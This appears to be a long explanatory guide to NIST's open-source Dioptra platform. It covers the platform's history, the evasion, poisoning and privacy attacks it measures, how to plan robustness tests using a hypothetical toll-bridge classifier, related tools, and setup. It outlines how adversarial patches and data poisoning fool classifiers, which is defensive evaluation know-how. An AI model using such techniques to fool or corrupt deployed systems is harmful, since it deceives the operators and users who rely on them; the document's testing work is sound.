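# Dioptra, NIST's open-source platform for testing AI models against adversarial attacks

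## What Dioptra is and how it came about

Dioptra is free, open-source software for testing how well AI models withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement science and technical standards, develops it at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) with engineers from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. NIST's *Dioptra Overview* defines it as a platform for assessing the "trustworthy characteristics" of AI models, which include security, safety, reliability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The work began with security. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, the developers first built the tool to measure attacks on image classifiers (models that name what a picture shows), and users could adapt it to other kinds of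 model, such as speech recognition.

In a basic test, the user runs a model on a set of inputs and counts how many it gets right, then repeats the run under attack and compares the two counts. Suppose a model correctly names 950 of 1,000 photographs of road signs, but only 400 after an attacker alters the pixels. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it gets right, is 95%. Its robust accuracy, the share it gets right under that attack, is 40%, or 55 percentage points lower. Dioptra performs both runs and records which model, data, code and settings produced each result. The user supplies the model and the attack, or connects existing Python packages that provide them.

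### Models, training data and three kinds of attack

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) uses "machine learning" to mean the parts of an AI system that learn from data to perform a task. This learning produces a model, a mathematical function that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "stop". The function often has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples called training data. For a model that reads road signs, the training data would be thousands of photographs, each labelled with the correct name. An attacker can interfere during training or afterward.

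In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the model itself alone. NIST's *Motivation*, the part of the documentation that explains why the agency built Dioptra, describes two forms for images: a layer of noise too faint for a person to notice, and a visible, colourful patch that the attacker prints and places in front of the camera. A patch on a stop sign might make a car's vision system read it as a different sign, while the system still reads unpatched stop signs correctly.

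In a poisoning attack, the damage happens earlier, in the training data or the training process. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, NIST's July 2024 announcement of Dioptra's first full release, also uses a stop sign as its example: an adversary slips bad data into the training set, and the model learns to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The model can then misread signs that nobody has touched. The driver sees the same failure in both cases, but the remedies differ, since cleaning the training data does little about a sticker. A tester can measure evasion with one finished model and two sets of inputs, but measuring poisoning requires training the model twice, once on clean data and once on tampered data, and comparing the results.

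In a privacy attack, the attacker queries or inspects a model to learn about its training data or parameters. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records and let outsiders use it, someone could enter a neighbour's details, get an unusually confident answer, and infer that the neighbour's record was in the training set and hence that the neighbour had been a patient. Tabassi and colleagues list this as membership inference, alongside inversion (reconstructing training data) and extraction (copying the model). They called the whole group "oracle attacks", a term that also appears in older NIST texts. Accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks because a model can leak a great deal and still get every answer right, so the tester has to measure what the attacker learned.

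All three categories require an adversary. Tabassi and colleagues exclude design flaws and biased data because these are unintentional, so a model that misreads snow-covered stop signs is flawed but has not been attacked.

### The problem NIST built it for

In research on adversarial attacks, one group publishes an attack, a second publishes a defence that stops it, and a third finds a new attack that gets past the defence. NIST complains that most of this work evaluates a technique only "within a narrow range of conditions". That makes it hard to know whether a defence will work against other attacks, or on other models or datasets.

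Suppose one team reports that its defence preserves 70% accuracy on small images of handwritten digits, and another reports 45% for a different defence, tested on colour photographs against a stronger attack. The second defence may well be better, but nobody can tell from the two figures, because the dataset, the attack and probably the model all changed along with the defence. A fair comparison changes only the defence and holds everything else fixed, then repeats this for other attacks and datasets.

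Thorough testing is difficult because there are so many combinations to cover. Ten attacks, six defences, four model designs and five datasets make 1,200 combinations, and testing each attack at five strengths raises the total to 6,000. NIST calls this a "combinatorial explosion". If researchers write a new script for each combination, the scripts end up differing in small ways, such as how they load images or which version of a package they use, and a year later nobody can work out which script produced which figure.

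NIST responded with a modular design, in which a user can change one component, keep the rest, and have the platform log the run. This makes each comparison less work and the results easier to check. It does not reduce the number of combinations, and each one still takes computing time. It also does not identify which of the 1,200 resemble the threat that a real system faces, and a complete record of a test does not mean the test was well chosen.

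### From a draft taxonomy to version 1.1.0

Before Dioptra, NIST developed a vocabulary for describing attacks on AI models. Elham Tabassi of NIST and four co-authors at MITRE distilled more than a dozen earlier surveys into one scheme with a glossary, and NIST released the draft for public comment on October 30, 2019. The scheme covers attacks, defences and consequences. Consequences have their own heading because the harm depends on the defence as well as the attack, and may differ from what the attacker intended. The draft also classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box (the attacker has the model's parameters) to black-box (the attacker has only inputs and outputs).

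The draft had four attack techniques, although later accounts tend to say it had three. The fourth was data access, in which the attacker obtains training data. The draft grouped it with poisoning as an attack on the training phase. NIST's current documentation lists only evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as broad categories. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a successor and has kept revising the taxonomy since, most recently in a November 2026 draft that NIST (2026) describes as focused on attacks on AI agents.

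Tabassi and colleagues did not try to quantify how likely the attacks were or how much harm they would do. They expected risk to depend heavily on where an organisation uses a model. Measuring the effect of an attack on a given model takes experiments, and the NCCoE built a testbed to run them. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described the testbed as already built; NIST dates the record June 14, 2021. One of the five authors, Julian Sexton, had also worked on the taxonomy. The testbed's purpose was narrower then than it is now. Booth and colleagues described security evaluations in which researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defences.

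Open-source development started in 2022, a NIST spokesperson later told SC Media. On July 13 of that year, Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist and first author of the 2021 documentation, spoke to the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which advises NIST, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office on the security of federal information systems. The agenda, NIST's *Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board (ISPAB) July 2022 Meeting* (2022), lists his talk as "Artificial Intelligence Security Metrics and Threats". The NCCoE showed the first iteration of Dioptra at the meeting, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*. Booth mainly cautioned that plenty of metrics exist, and that people should think about which they use and how those relate to their own deployments.

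The NCCoE also gave a public webinar on the platform on April 20, 2023, which NIST keeps online as *Overview of the NCCoE's Dioptra* (2023). By then the NCCoE's ambitions for the platform had widened. In its description of the event, it put the immediate focus on security and resilience, but wrote that users could "easily" add measurements of other trustworthy characteristics. This was a claim about the platform's modular design, which can accept a fairness measurement as readily as an attack if someone writes the code for it.

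Dioptra had existed for at least three years, and outsiders had been able to follow its development for two, when NIST released version 1.0.0 on July 26, 2024. The release ended the alpha stage, the early pre-release period in which developers expect to change a program heavily. Many people date the tool from that day, understandably, since NIST's announcement called it a new software package and counted it among the two of its five products that "appear today for the first time".

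The spokesperson named three main additions since the alpha: a web interface, user authentication and provenance tracking. Users could now set up and follow experiments in a browser. Authentication identified who was logged in, although NIST still listed access controls, which limit what each person may do, as "coming soon". Provenance tracking, which bears most directly on the problem of incomparable results, records the history of every element of an experiment so that a second person can reproduce a result or find out why it will not reproduce. NIST hoped that government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses would use the release to check the claims developers make about their own systems. *Dioptra Test Platform*, NIST's catalogue entry for the software, lists four authors from NIST and eleven from MITRE.

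The timing of the release was tied to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. July 26 was the 270th day after the order, and NIST offered Dioptra as its response to section 4.1(ii)(B), which required the agency to help with model testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Development continued nonetheless. At its *Project Portfolio Webinar* (2026) on February 19, 2026, NCCoE listed Dioptra among its active projects and gave "enhancements to Dioptra's evaluation capabilities" as the next step. Version 1.1.0 was uploaded to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue from which Python users install software, early the same day, Greenwich time. It is unclear whether the enhancements were those in 1.1.0 or others still to come. As of May 2026, PyPI (2026) listed no later version. The January 2026 dates that PyPI gives for versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 are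 upload dates. The first full version, 1.0.0, was released a year and a half earlier.

The clearest practical change in version 1.1.0 is to installation. According to NIST's *Dioptra* pages, users of version 1.0.0 began by copying the source code and building the containers, the sealed packages in which the platform's services run. Users of version 1.1.0 download ready-made containers instead, including ones for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries. The installable package also grew from about 435 to 596 kilobytes, so it contains new code as well. Access controls were still listed as "coming soon".

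NIST also reworded its description of Dioptra's purpose. In version 1.0.0, the software helped users to "assess, analyze, and track identified AI risks". In version 1.1.0, "identified AI risks" became "identified AI potential benefits and negative consequences". The change may mean little, since the lists of intended uses and key properties on the two versions' pages are identical. The *Dioptra Overview* and *Artificial Intelligence*, NCCoE's page on its AI projects, still have the older phrase, "AI risks".

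In another list of its projects, the NCCoE describes Dioptra as a platform for assessing "SI models". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", a label that NIST also used on its November 2026 taxonomy draft, and it does not indicate a new function. Slides for a genomics webinar in July 2026 are a better guide to the software's direction. In them, the NCCoE (2026) listed further development of Dioptra and tests with genomic models, a very different subject from photographs of road signs.

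## Deciding whether Dioptra fits and planning a test

Dioptra is free, but a tester still needs access to the model. The company that built the model has the model itself, the training data and the training code. A customer who has only a web address to send pictures to can install the same software but can run far fewer of the tests.

### Who can run which test

An evasion test needs the least access. For the black-box version, the tester needs only labelled images and a way to send them to the model. The white-box version also needs the model's weights, which the attack program uses to find the pixel changes that will do the most damage. A poisoning test needs the training data, the training code and enough computing time to retrain the model. A membership inference test needs query access and a list of some records that were in the training data and some that were not, so that the tester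 can check the attack's guesses.

NIST envisions six main uses for Dioptra, each with its own kind of user. The table shows what those users usually have.

| User | Weights | Training data | Training code | Labelled test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (first party) | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer (second party) | Only if the vendor hands over a copy | Rarely | Rarely | Can collect its own |
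| Auditor (third party) | Depends on the contract or the law | Depends on the contract or the law | Depends on the contract or the law | Should collect its own |
| Researcher | Yes, for public models | Yes, for public datasets | Usually | Yes |
| Challenge organiser | Yes, for the models it provides | Usually | Usually | Yes, and hides it from competitors |
| Red team | Whatever the host grants | Whatever the host grants | Whatever the host grants | Usually from the host |

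Developers would use Dioptra throughout development, for instance by running the same attacks on every new version of a model to see whether a change made it more vulnerable. They are the only commercial party that can routinely test for poisoning. If they started from someone else's pretrained model, though, they can't test fully for it, because they have the weights but not the original training data.

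Buyers would test a model before paying for it, perhaps by running identical attacks on two vendors' products. Their one advantage over the vendor is that they can photograph the things they want the model to recognise. Without the weights, though, they can run only black-box attacks, and a model that withstands those may still be vulnerable to someone who has the weights. Buyers don't have this problem with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters.

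An auditor needs at least enough access to test the developer's claim. If a developer reports 70% robust accuracy under a white-box attack, nobody can check the figure without the model's weights. The auditor should also choose the test images, because the developer may have tuned the model on its own test images. If the developer ran its tests in Dioptra, the auditor could ask for the stored experiments and rerun them, which would reduce disputes about settings.

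Researchers have the easiest time because they mostly work with public models and datasets. They would use Dioptra mainly to track experiments. However, a finding about a public model may not apply to a commercial product.

Organisers of evaluation challenges, in which many teams attack or defend the same model, would use Dioptra as the common platform. They have to hide the test answers from competitors. Dioptra does not yet have access controls, so a cautious organiser would keep the answers on a separate installation.

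NIST envisions organisations exposing their models in a controlled environment to red teams, the people they ask to attack their own systems. How much access to give a red team depends on which attacker the organisation worries about. A team with the model's weights can look for the worst case, while one with only query access is closer to an outsider. According to Nextgov, NIST also said in 2022 that the testbed might eventually serve consumers who want to verify how someone assessed a product. Most consumers have none of the access listed in the table, so they could at most read the record of someone else's test.

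### Permission to test a vendor's model

A customer who can send images to a vendor's model does not necessarily have the right to attack it. *AI Testing*, a note by the US law firm Pillsbury, advises customers who plan to use Dioptra on a vendor's service to check first that the licence does not rule out testing the software, and that the test will not disrupt the service or break the vendor's acceptable-use policy. It also suggests running the testing tool locally where possible, so that the customer does not have to host the model with a third party or share it with one.

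A black-box attack can send thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which can look like abuse to a vendor's security staff. Written permission should therefore name the kinds of attack, the number of queries, the dates, and who may see the results. The best time to ask for it is before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale.

A buyer whose vendor refuses has to rely on tests by others, and NIST may become one source. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a new NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in select areas. It is unclear whether those areas will include resistance to attack.

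### Planning the test

According to Nextgov, NIST recommended in 2022 that researchers planning tests with Dioptra identify their threat and deployment assumptions, determine which attacks are relevant, build experiments and synthesise the results, and identify metrics for the highest-priority risks. NIST also asked whether the system needs machine learning at all.

The first question in Nextgov's list should be whether the system needs machine learning, because if it doesn't, the rest of the plan is unnecessary. The list puts metrics last, but a tester should choose them before running any tests, since someone who has seen the results can pick whichever measure looks best.

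In a hypothetical example, a small public authority runs a toll bridge and charges $4 for a car and $20 for a truck. A vendor offers it an image classifier that identifies each vehicle's class from a photograph.

**Is machine learning needed?** It may not be. A sensor in the road can count axles, and a sticker on a vehicle can't change the count. But many delivery trucks have two axles, as cars do, so the sensor alone would undercharge them. The authority could send only two-axle vehicles to the classifier, so that fewer vehicles depend on it. Suppose most of the authority's trucks have two axles and it decides to go ahead with the classifier.

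**Threat and deployment assumptions.** In its genomics webinar slides, NIST (2026) lists questions to ask at this stage: what the task is, where and when you can control the environment, what an adversary might want, which components the AI system depends on, and which functions depend on it. It contrasts a security checkpoint, where the operator controls the surroundings, with automated driving, where nobody does.

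The bridge is somewhere in between. The authority controls the camera and the lighting, but not the weather or what people stick on their trucks. The likely attackers are truck owners who want to save $16. They can change how the truck looks, but they can't touch the image file or see the weights, and they have to cross the bridge for each attempt. The billing system depends on both the classifier and a licence-plate reader. The authority could use the plate to look up the vehicle's registered class, which might protect the tolls better than any change to the model.

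Testers often skip this kind of thinking, even though the most feasible attack in this case may be a muddy tarpaulin. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue that existing evaluations of these threats focus on technical robustness and overlook the deployment environment, the system's dependencies and whether an attack is feasible.

**Relevant attacks.** NIST's taxonomy is a useful checklist of attacks. The 2025 edition fits a toll camera better than the new draft, which has an index of attacks but concentrates on agents. Dioptra's documentation cites the 2025 edition for attacks on predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). The draft is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

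An attacker could add faint pixel noise only by altering the file between the camera and the model, so the test should exclude it unless the authority also worries about someone breaking into its network. The test should include a printed patch on the side of the truck. Drivers cannot easily design a patch against the vendor's model, but they could design one against a public vehicle classifier and hope that it works on both, so the tester should do the same. The test should also include the tarpaulin, which needs no attack software.

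Poisoning is harder to rule out. If the vendor retrains its model on customers' photographs, using labels corrected after billing disputes, drivers could introduce wrong labels by disputing correct bills. The authority cannot test this because it has no training data, so it should ask how the vendor checks those labels.

**Metrics.** The authority wants to know how often a disguised truck passes as a car. Suppose it has photographs of 400 trucks and the model classifies 380 correctly. With a patch added, the model labels 95 of those 380 trucks as cars, so the attack success rate is 95 out of 380, or 25%. Overall accuracy would barely change if the 400 trucks were part of a set of 10,000 vehicles, because the 95 new errors would lower it by less than one percentage point.

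**Experiments and results.** The authority runs the model on the same trucks with and without each disguise, by day and by night, and then has to make a decision based on the results. Suppose 200 trucks cross each day, 2% of their drivers try a patch, and 25% of those attempts succeed. That is one success a day, which costs $16, or about $5,800 a year. If a working patch spreads online and 20% of drivers try it, the annual loss is about $58,000. Dioptra can help measure the 25% success rate, but the 2% and 20% are guesses about how many drivers will try a patch, and the loss depends on them just as much. The authority should also decide what loss it would tolerate before it sees the results, because afterward it will be tempted to accept whatever loss it finds.

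### How a plan grows, and how to cut it

The bridge test is small because the authority has one model to judge. A team that wants to know which defence works best in general faces a much larger plan. Here is another invented one:

- 6 attacks
- 5 strengths for each attack (how much of the image it may change, or by how much)
- 4 defences, one of which is no defence at all
- 3 architectures, meaning model designs
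- 2 datasets
- 3 random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices made during training and in some attacks

Multiplying these gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 2,160 jobs, where a job is one run with particular settings. At ten minutes each, they take 360 machine-hours, or 15 days on one machine. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, NIST officially tested the platform on a server with four graphics processors. Four processors working in parallel would finish the jobs in under four days.

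The ten minutes cover attacking and scoring a trained model, but not training it. If every defence needs its own training run, the plan contains 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 different models, each tested against the same 30 combinations of attack and strength. Saving each model after training and loading it for every attack keeps the total at 72 training runs, whereas a script that trains a new model for every job would need 2,160.

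The simplest way to shrink the plan is to cut one factor. The table shows what each cut saves when the rest of the plan stays the same.

| Cut | Jobs left | Machine-hours | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attacks to 2 | 720 | 120 | Any warning about the four attacks it dropped |
| 5 strengths to 2 | 864 | 144 | The point between the two at which the model starts to fail |
| 4 defences to 2 | 1,080 | 180 | The chance that a dropped defence was the best |
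| 3 architectures to 1 | 720 | 120 | Evidence that a defence works on other designs |
| 2 datasets to 1 | 1,080 | 180 | Evidence that the result holds for other images |
| 3 seeds to 1 | 720 | 120 | Any idea of how far luck affected the result |

What to cut from the test depends on its purpose. A buyer who will install only one architecture can drop the others, but a researcher who claims that a defence works in general needs to keep them. Cutting seeds can make the comparison between defences unreliable, even though the results look just as complete. If one defence beats another by two points on a single seed, a second seed might reverse the order. The run with no defence should always stay, because it is needed to measure how much the other defences helped.

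A staged plan usually gives up less. In the first round, the team runs all six attacks at full strength with one seed, which takes 144 jobs. It then keeps the two most promising defences and, say, the two attacks that did the most damage to them, and runs those at all five strengths with three seeds, for another 360 jobs. The total is 504 jobs, or 84 machine-hours instead of 360. The team should choose the attacks by their results against the surviving defences because the attacks that do the most damage overall may not be the ones that hurt those defences most. The first round may still discard a good defence or a damaging attack by chance.

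The toll authority can run a much larger test. Testing one model on every combination of two disguises, three sizes, the vendor's protective setting on and off, two sets of photographs and three seeds takes 72 jobs, which one machine can finish in 12 hours.

Dioptra runs whatever plan the user gives it, but it may later offer some help with planning. NIST (2026) says in its announcement of the genomics webinar that the NCCoE is developing features to improve usability and "aid in the design of experiments".

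### Other tools for predictive models

Several other free tools overlap with Dioptra, and some of them work well alongside it.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defences that testers call from their own code, organising the runs and keeping the records themselves. Dioptra mainly handles those two tasks and leaves the user to supply the attacks, so a user can run ART's attacks inside Dioptra rather than choose between them. According to JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*, the Linux Foundation AI and Data Foundation maintains ART.

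Armory is the closest thing to a rival. It came out of GARD, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to defend machine learning against deception. DARPA (2021) describes it as a testbed where researchers test their defences against known attacks in set scenarios, then alter the scenarios to see whether the defences still work. Armory uses ART, so it both supplies attacks and runs repeatable evaluations. Its ready-made scenarios would suit someone who has invented a defence and wants to try it quickly. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Armory, so a new user should check the date of its latest release before building on it.

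HEART and MAITE belong to JATIC, the US Defense Department's programme for AI testing tools. HEART is a selection of ART's attacks for the department's testers. JATIC gives three criteria for choosing among its methods: whether someone could carry out the attack in the physical world, what kind of change it makes to the input, and whether it is white-box or black-box. The toll authority could use the first to find patch attacks and skip pixel noise. HEART also includes worked examples, metadata for checking the quality of an assessment, and a graphical application for people who write little code.

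MAITE helps testers combine separately written tools, which rarely fit together. One library may expect images in batches while another supplies them one at a time, and testers lose a lot of time to such mismatches because someone has to write code to translate. JATIC's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* sets out standard forms for five components: datasets, data loaders, augmentations (changes to the data), models and metrics. A checking program can then flag a component that does not fit before anyone runs the test. Dioptra has a type system that does a similar check for its plugins, the packages of Python code that users add to it. MAITE supplies no attacks and does not keep a history of experiments. HEART follows MAITE's standards, so testers can combine it with other JATIC tools. It is unclear how actively JATIC still maintains HEART and MAITE.

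Of the five, only Dioptra and Armory organise whole experiments, and Dioptra is the one with a recent release.

Dioptra is often unnecessary. If one person wants to run two or three attacks on one model and report the result once, a short script that calls ART is enough, as long as it fixes the random seeds and saves the settings, package versions and results together. A few nested loops in such a script could run the toll authority's 72 jobs. A tester who wants a better record can add MLflow, a free program for logging experiments, which Dioptra also uses.

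Dioptra becomes worth the effort when several people share the work, when a team will repeat the test on each new version of a model, or when an auditor will later want to see exactly what happened. Someone has to install and maintain its services, which include a database, a job queue and a web interface. A team that already has a reliable system for running and logging experiments may gain little by switching.

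### Who uses it

There is very little public evidence that anyone outside NIST and its contractors uses Dioptra. Searches of arXiv, the main server for machine-learning preprints, find no study that reports results produced with it. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a catalogue of AI tools and invites users to describe their experience, but its entry for Dioptra had no use cases in April 2026.

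Neither fact proves that nobody uses Dioptra. Companies seldom publish security tests of their own products, researchers don't always name their software, and the OECD depends on volunteers. Dioptra evidently had some early users. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media in 2024 that their feedback had helped shape the tool, but did not name them.

The clearest current user is NIST. NIST and MITRE staff are using Dioptra to train and test a genomics model from NIST. The NCCoE says it is developing projects to produce practical guidance "using a test platform like Dioptra". In June 2026, it still listed its Dioptra project as "Preparing Draft".

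Nobody outside the project has reported how long a first test in Dioptra takes or what tends to go wrong, and new users have few independent results to compare with their own. A sensible first project is therefore a small one with a known answer, such as using Dioptra to repeat an attack the team has already run with a script. If the two results differ, the team can find the mistake before starting the full plan, which takes 360 machine-hours.

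## Setting up Dioptra and building an experiment

Even a small first project, such as repeating one known attack, requires installing Dioptra and arranging the test code in the form it expects. Most of the new terms describe how a test moves through the software, so it helps to follow one test from start to finish.

### The path of one job

Suppose the toll authority wants to know how many trucks pass as cars when they carry a printed patch, and a tester has already written the code. In Dioptra's web interface, the tester picks the workflow, enters the patch size and submits the job. A script can submit the same job through Dioptra's Python client library. The web interface is easier for a single job, but a short loop in a script saves a lot of clicking when there are 72 jobs.

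Both routes lead to the application programming interface (API), the program that receives every request. NIST's *Architecture Overview* describes it as central to the design. The API adds the job to a queue, a waiting list held in a fast database called Redis, rather than running the test itself.

A worker runs the test. Each worker is a container with Python and the libraries a test needs, and it takes jobs one at a time from one named queue. In this case, the worker loads the photographs, adds the patch, gets the model's predictions and counts the trucks labelled as cars.

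Dioptra then saves numbers, such as the 25% attack success rate, as metrics attached to the job, and files, such as a trained model or a set of patched photographs, as artifacts. The standard installation keeps artifacts in MinIO, a file store that works like Amazon's S3 but runs on the user's own machine.

Because these parts are separate, an organisation can put the workers on a machine with powerful graphics processors (GPUs) and everything else on an ordinary server. It can also run the whole platform on a laptop, though NIST warns of "strong computational constraints".

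### Installing the platform

The computer needs Docker and Python 3.11 or later. The user first downloads five container images, the files from which Docker creates and runs containers. Three are for the core services and two are for workers, one with PyTorch and one with TensorFlow. The five total about 10 gigabytes in the version 1.0.0 example listing in NIST's *Download the Container Images*. NIST signs the images and recommends checking the signatures. The check is worthwhile because the workers will handle the organisation's models and data.

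The user then runs cruft, a program that creates a folder of configuration files from NIST's template. It prompts for 14 settings, and NIST's *Deployment Template Reference* lists a default for each. Two defaults usually need changing on a laptop. The default server name is a made-up web address, which the user should replace with an underscore. The datasets folder setting is blank by default, so the workers can't read photographs on the laptop until the user enters a folder.

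Next, a script generates passwords and prepares the storage. According to NIST's *Prepare Your Deployment*, the command `docker compose up -d` then starts all the services, and the user can open Dioptra in a browser on the same machine.

NIST's *Build the Container Images* recommends building the images from source code only for users who want to modify them or can't reach the GitHub registry that hosts them.

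### What a laptop can handle

The default installation has one TensorFlow worker and one PyTorch worker, both of which run on the CPU. Both also include the attack library ART, according to NIST's *Queues and Workers*, so a tester can use its attacks without installing anything else.

If all of the toll authority's jobs use PyTorch, the TensorFlow worker sits idle, and 72 ten-minute jobs take 12 hours, the same as with one worker. The user can add a second PyTorch worker, but it would share a processor and memory with the first, so it may not halve the time.

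GPU workers are optional. They need an Nvidia card and Nvidia's container software, and each worker requires its own GPU, so a server with four GPUs can run at most four. A laptop without a suitable GPU can still run the tutorials, black-box tests of a vendor's remote model, and attacks on small image classifiers, but training the 72 models in the larger plan would be very slow on it.

A job can run out of memory before it runs out of time, because its steps pass data to each other in memory. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 0.6 megabytes when stored as the 32-bit numbers that many models use. Ten thousand of them take about 6 gigabytes, and an attack that makes an altered copy of each needs another 6. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would have to fit those 12 gigabytes alongside the operating system, the model and Dioptra's own services. Testing 1,000 photographs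 at a time reduces the 12 gigabytes to 1.2.

### From Python functions to a job

The user needs an account and a queue before starting. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* then divides the work into five steps.

The first is to write the test as ordinary Python functions. For the bridge, there might be one that loads photographs, one that adds the patch, one that asks the model for its answers, and this one, which calculates the attack success rate:

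```python
from dioptra import pyplugs

@pyplugs.register
def share_called_car(predictions: list) -> float:
    return predictions.count("car") / len(predictions)
```

The line that starts with @ marks the function as one that Dioptra can run. Dividing the work among four small functions lets the tester try a different disguise by replacing only the function that adds the patch, rather than rewriting one large function.

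The second step is to register the functions in a plugin, which is a folder of Python files. Once registered, a function becomes a task. The tester gives Dioptra the task's name, plus the name and type of each input and output. The input names must match those in the code exactly. NIST's *Plugins* strongly recommends writing types into the code, like `list` and `float` above, because Dioptra can then fill in the input types.

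The third step is to define an entrypoint, the reusable workflow. NIST's *Entrypoints* divides it into six parts:

- parameters, the settings that can change from run to run, such as the patch size
- artifact parameters, for files saved by earlier jobs
- the plugins whose tasks it can use
- the task graph, which links the tasks
- the artifact task graph, which lists the outputs to save
- one or more queues

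The tester writes both graphs in YAML, a text format that shows structure by indentation.

The fourth step is to create an experiment and attach the entrypoint to it. An experiment groups related entrypoints and jobs. The bridge test could be one experiment with an entrypoint for patches and another for tarpaulins.

The fifth step is to run a job, choosing a value for each parameter. The 72 jobs can reuse the same entrypoints with different values.

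Anything a task returns disappears when the job ends unless the entrypoint saves it as an artifact or the code logs it as a metric. The function above returns the attack success rate but doesn't log it. A tester who forgot to log or save the rate would see the job finish normally but have no record of the result.

### What the type check can and cannot catch

Before a job runs, Dioptra checks that each task will get the input types the tester registered for it. If a task expects a table of data but the tester gives it the table's file name, which is text, Dioptra flags the mismatch. Without this check, the tester might discover the mistake only after hours of training.

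The check compares only the declared types, not the data. NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* says it is "not sufficient for correctness". In the bridge test, the attack success rate should cover only the 380 trucks that the model classified correctly without a patch. Suppose the tester mistakenly supplies the predictions for all 400, and the model labels 12 of the other 20 as cars. The calculated rate is then 107 out of 400, or about 27%, instead of 25%. The check still passes because both sets of predictions are lists of text.

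A more damaging mistake is writing an attack function that alters the original photographs instead of a copy. Later steps that should use the unaltered photographs then get patched ones. Clean accuracy comes out as low as robust accuracy, so the attack looks harmless. NIST's type rules assume that tasks never change their inputs, but Dioptra can't enforce this because tasks are ordinary Python functions. Measuring clean accuracy in a separate job with no attack would expose the mistake.

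A type in Dioptra can be just a name, so careful naming lets the check catch more errors. If the tester declares `training_photos` and `test_photos` as separate types, the check will reject an attempt to train on the test set, even though both are the same type in Python. The tester can also make both subtypes of `photos`, so that an attack written for `photos` accepts either.

An input declared with the built-in type `any` accepts everything, so the type check can't catch a wrong value there. An output declared as `any` can go only to inputs that are also `any`, so using `any` for an output tends to lead to using it elsewhere.

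If two teams define the same table structure under different names, Dioptra treats the types as incompatible. The teams have to agree on a name before they can combine their plugins.

### How the task graph sets the order

NIST's *Task Graph* works through an example with five steps. The table lists them in the order in which they appear in the file.

| Step | What it does | Uses the output of | Explicit dependency |
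|---|---|---|---|
| `rng` | Sets the random seed to 1234 | – | – |
| `trained_model` | Trains a model | – | `rng` |
| `predictions` | Runs the defended model on test data | `defended_model` | `rng` |
| `defended_model` | Trains the model further on attacked inputs, a defence known as adversarial training | `trained_model` | `rng` |
| `metrics` | Scores the predictions | `predictions` | – |

The third step uses a model that doesn't exist until the fourth step has run, so running the file from top to bottom would fail. Dioptra works out the order from what each step needs. This is how the third step looks in the file:

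```yaml
predictions:
  predict:
    model: $defended_model
    dataset: $testing_ds
    samples: $num_samples
  dependencies: [rng]
```

The first line names the step, and Dioptra stores the step's output under that name. The second line names the task to run. A dollar sign marks a reference to either another step's output or one of the entrypoint's parameters. Since `$defended_model` is the output of another step, Dioptra runs that step first, and that step in turn depends on `trained_model`. These dependencies allow only one order: `rng`, `trained_model`, `defended_model`, `predictions`, `metrics`. The order of the steps in the file doesn't matter. The dependencies can't form a loop, because no step in the loop could run first.

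The line `dependencies: [rng]` makes the seed step run before training. It has to be explicit because no other step uses the seed step's output, so Dioptra can't determine this order from inputs and outputs alone. If the seed step ran after training, the job would still finish and the results would look normal, but a second run could produce a different model.

NIST's example has that line in three steps. Only the training step needs it, because the other two already wait for the trained model. Including it in all three is still a good habit, because if someone later replaces the training step with a saved model, the adversarial training will still wait for the seed.

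The example shows the syntax well, but it would be a poor test of a defence. It scores only the defended model, so nobody could tell how much the defence helped. The score could be either clean or robust accuracy, depending on whether the test data contains attacked images. A proper comparison needs predictions from the model with and without the defence, each on both unaltered and attacked images. The example also fixes the seed at 1234. To try three seeds, a team would need to make the seed a parameter and set its value for each job.

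### Passing a trained model to the next job

The team needs two entrypoints to train each of the 72 models in the larger plan only once, although one entrypoint could both train a model and attack it. The first entrypoint trains a model and saves it as an artifact. The second attacks a saved model, which the user selects through an artifact parameter when starting each job. The task graph refers to the model with a dollar sign, like any other input.

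The tester must supply an artifact task, a piece of code with one function for saving the model to a file and one for loading it. NIST's *Artifacts* explains that Dioptra links each artifact to a snapshot of the code that saved it and uses that snapshot to load it. The team can therefore still open old models after the plugin changes.

Dioptra won't let the user choose an artifact of the wrong type. But all 72 models could have the same type, so the user could still choose the wrong model. A script that records which job produced each model and passes on the right one is safer than choosing from a list 2,160 times.

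Separate entrypoints also protect long training runs. Dioptra saves artifacts only after every step in the task graph has succeeded, according to NIST's *Entrypoints* reference page. If a job trains a model for ten hours and then fails because of a typo in the scoring step, the model is lost unless the training code saved its own copy. If training has its own entrypoint, only the scoring job fails.

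### When a job fails

Most setup problems leave a recognisable sign.

| Problem | What the user sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No worker on the queue | The job waits and never starts | Check the queue's name and whether the worker is running |
| Missing Python package | The job starts, then fails with an import error in its log | Build a worker that contains the package |
| Mismatched types | Dioptra flags the workflow before it runs, or won't accept the chosen artifact | Correct the link or the declared type |
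| No access to the data | The log says that a file or folder doesn't exist | Connect the datasets folder to the workers |
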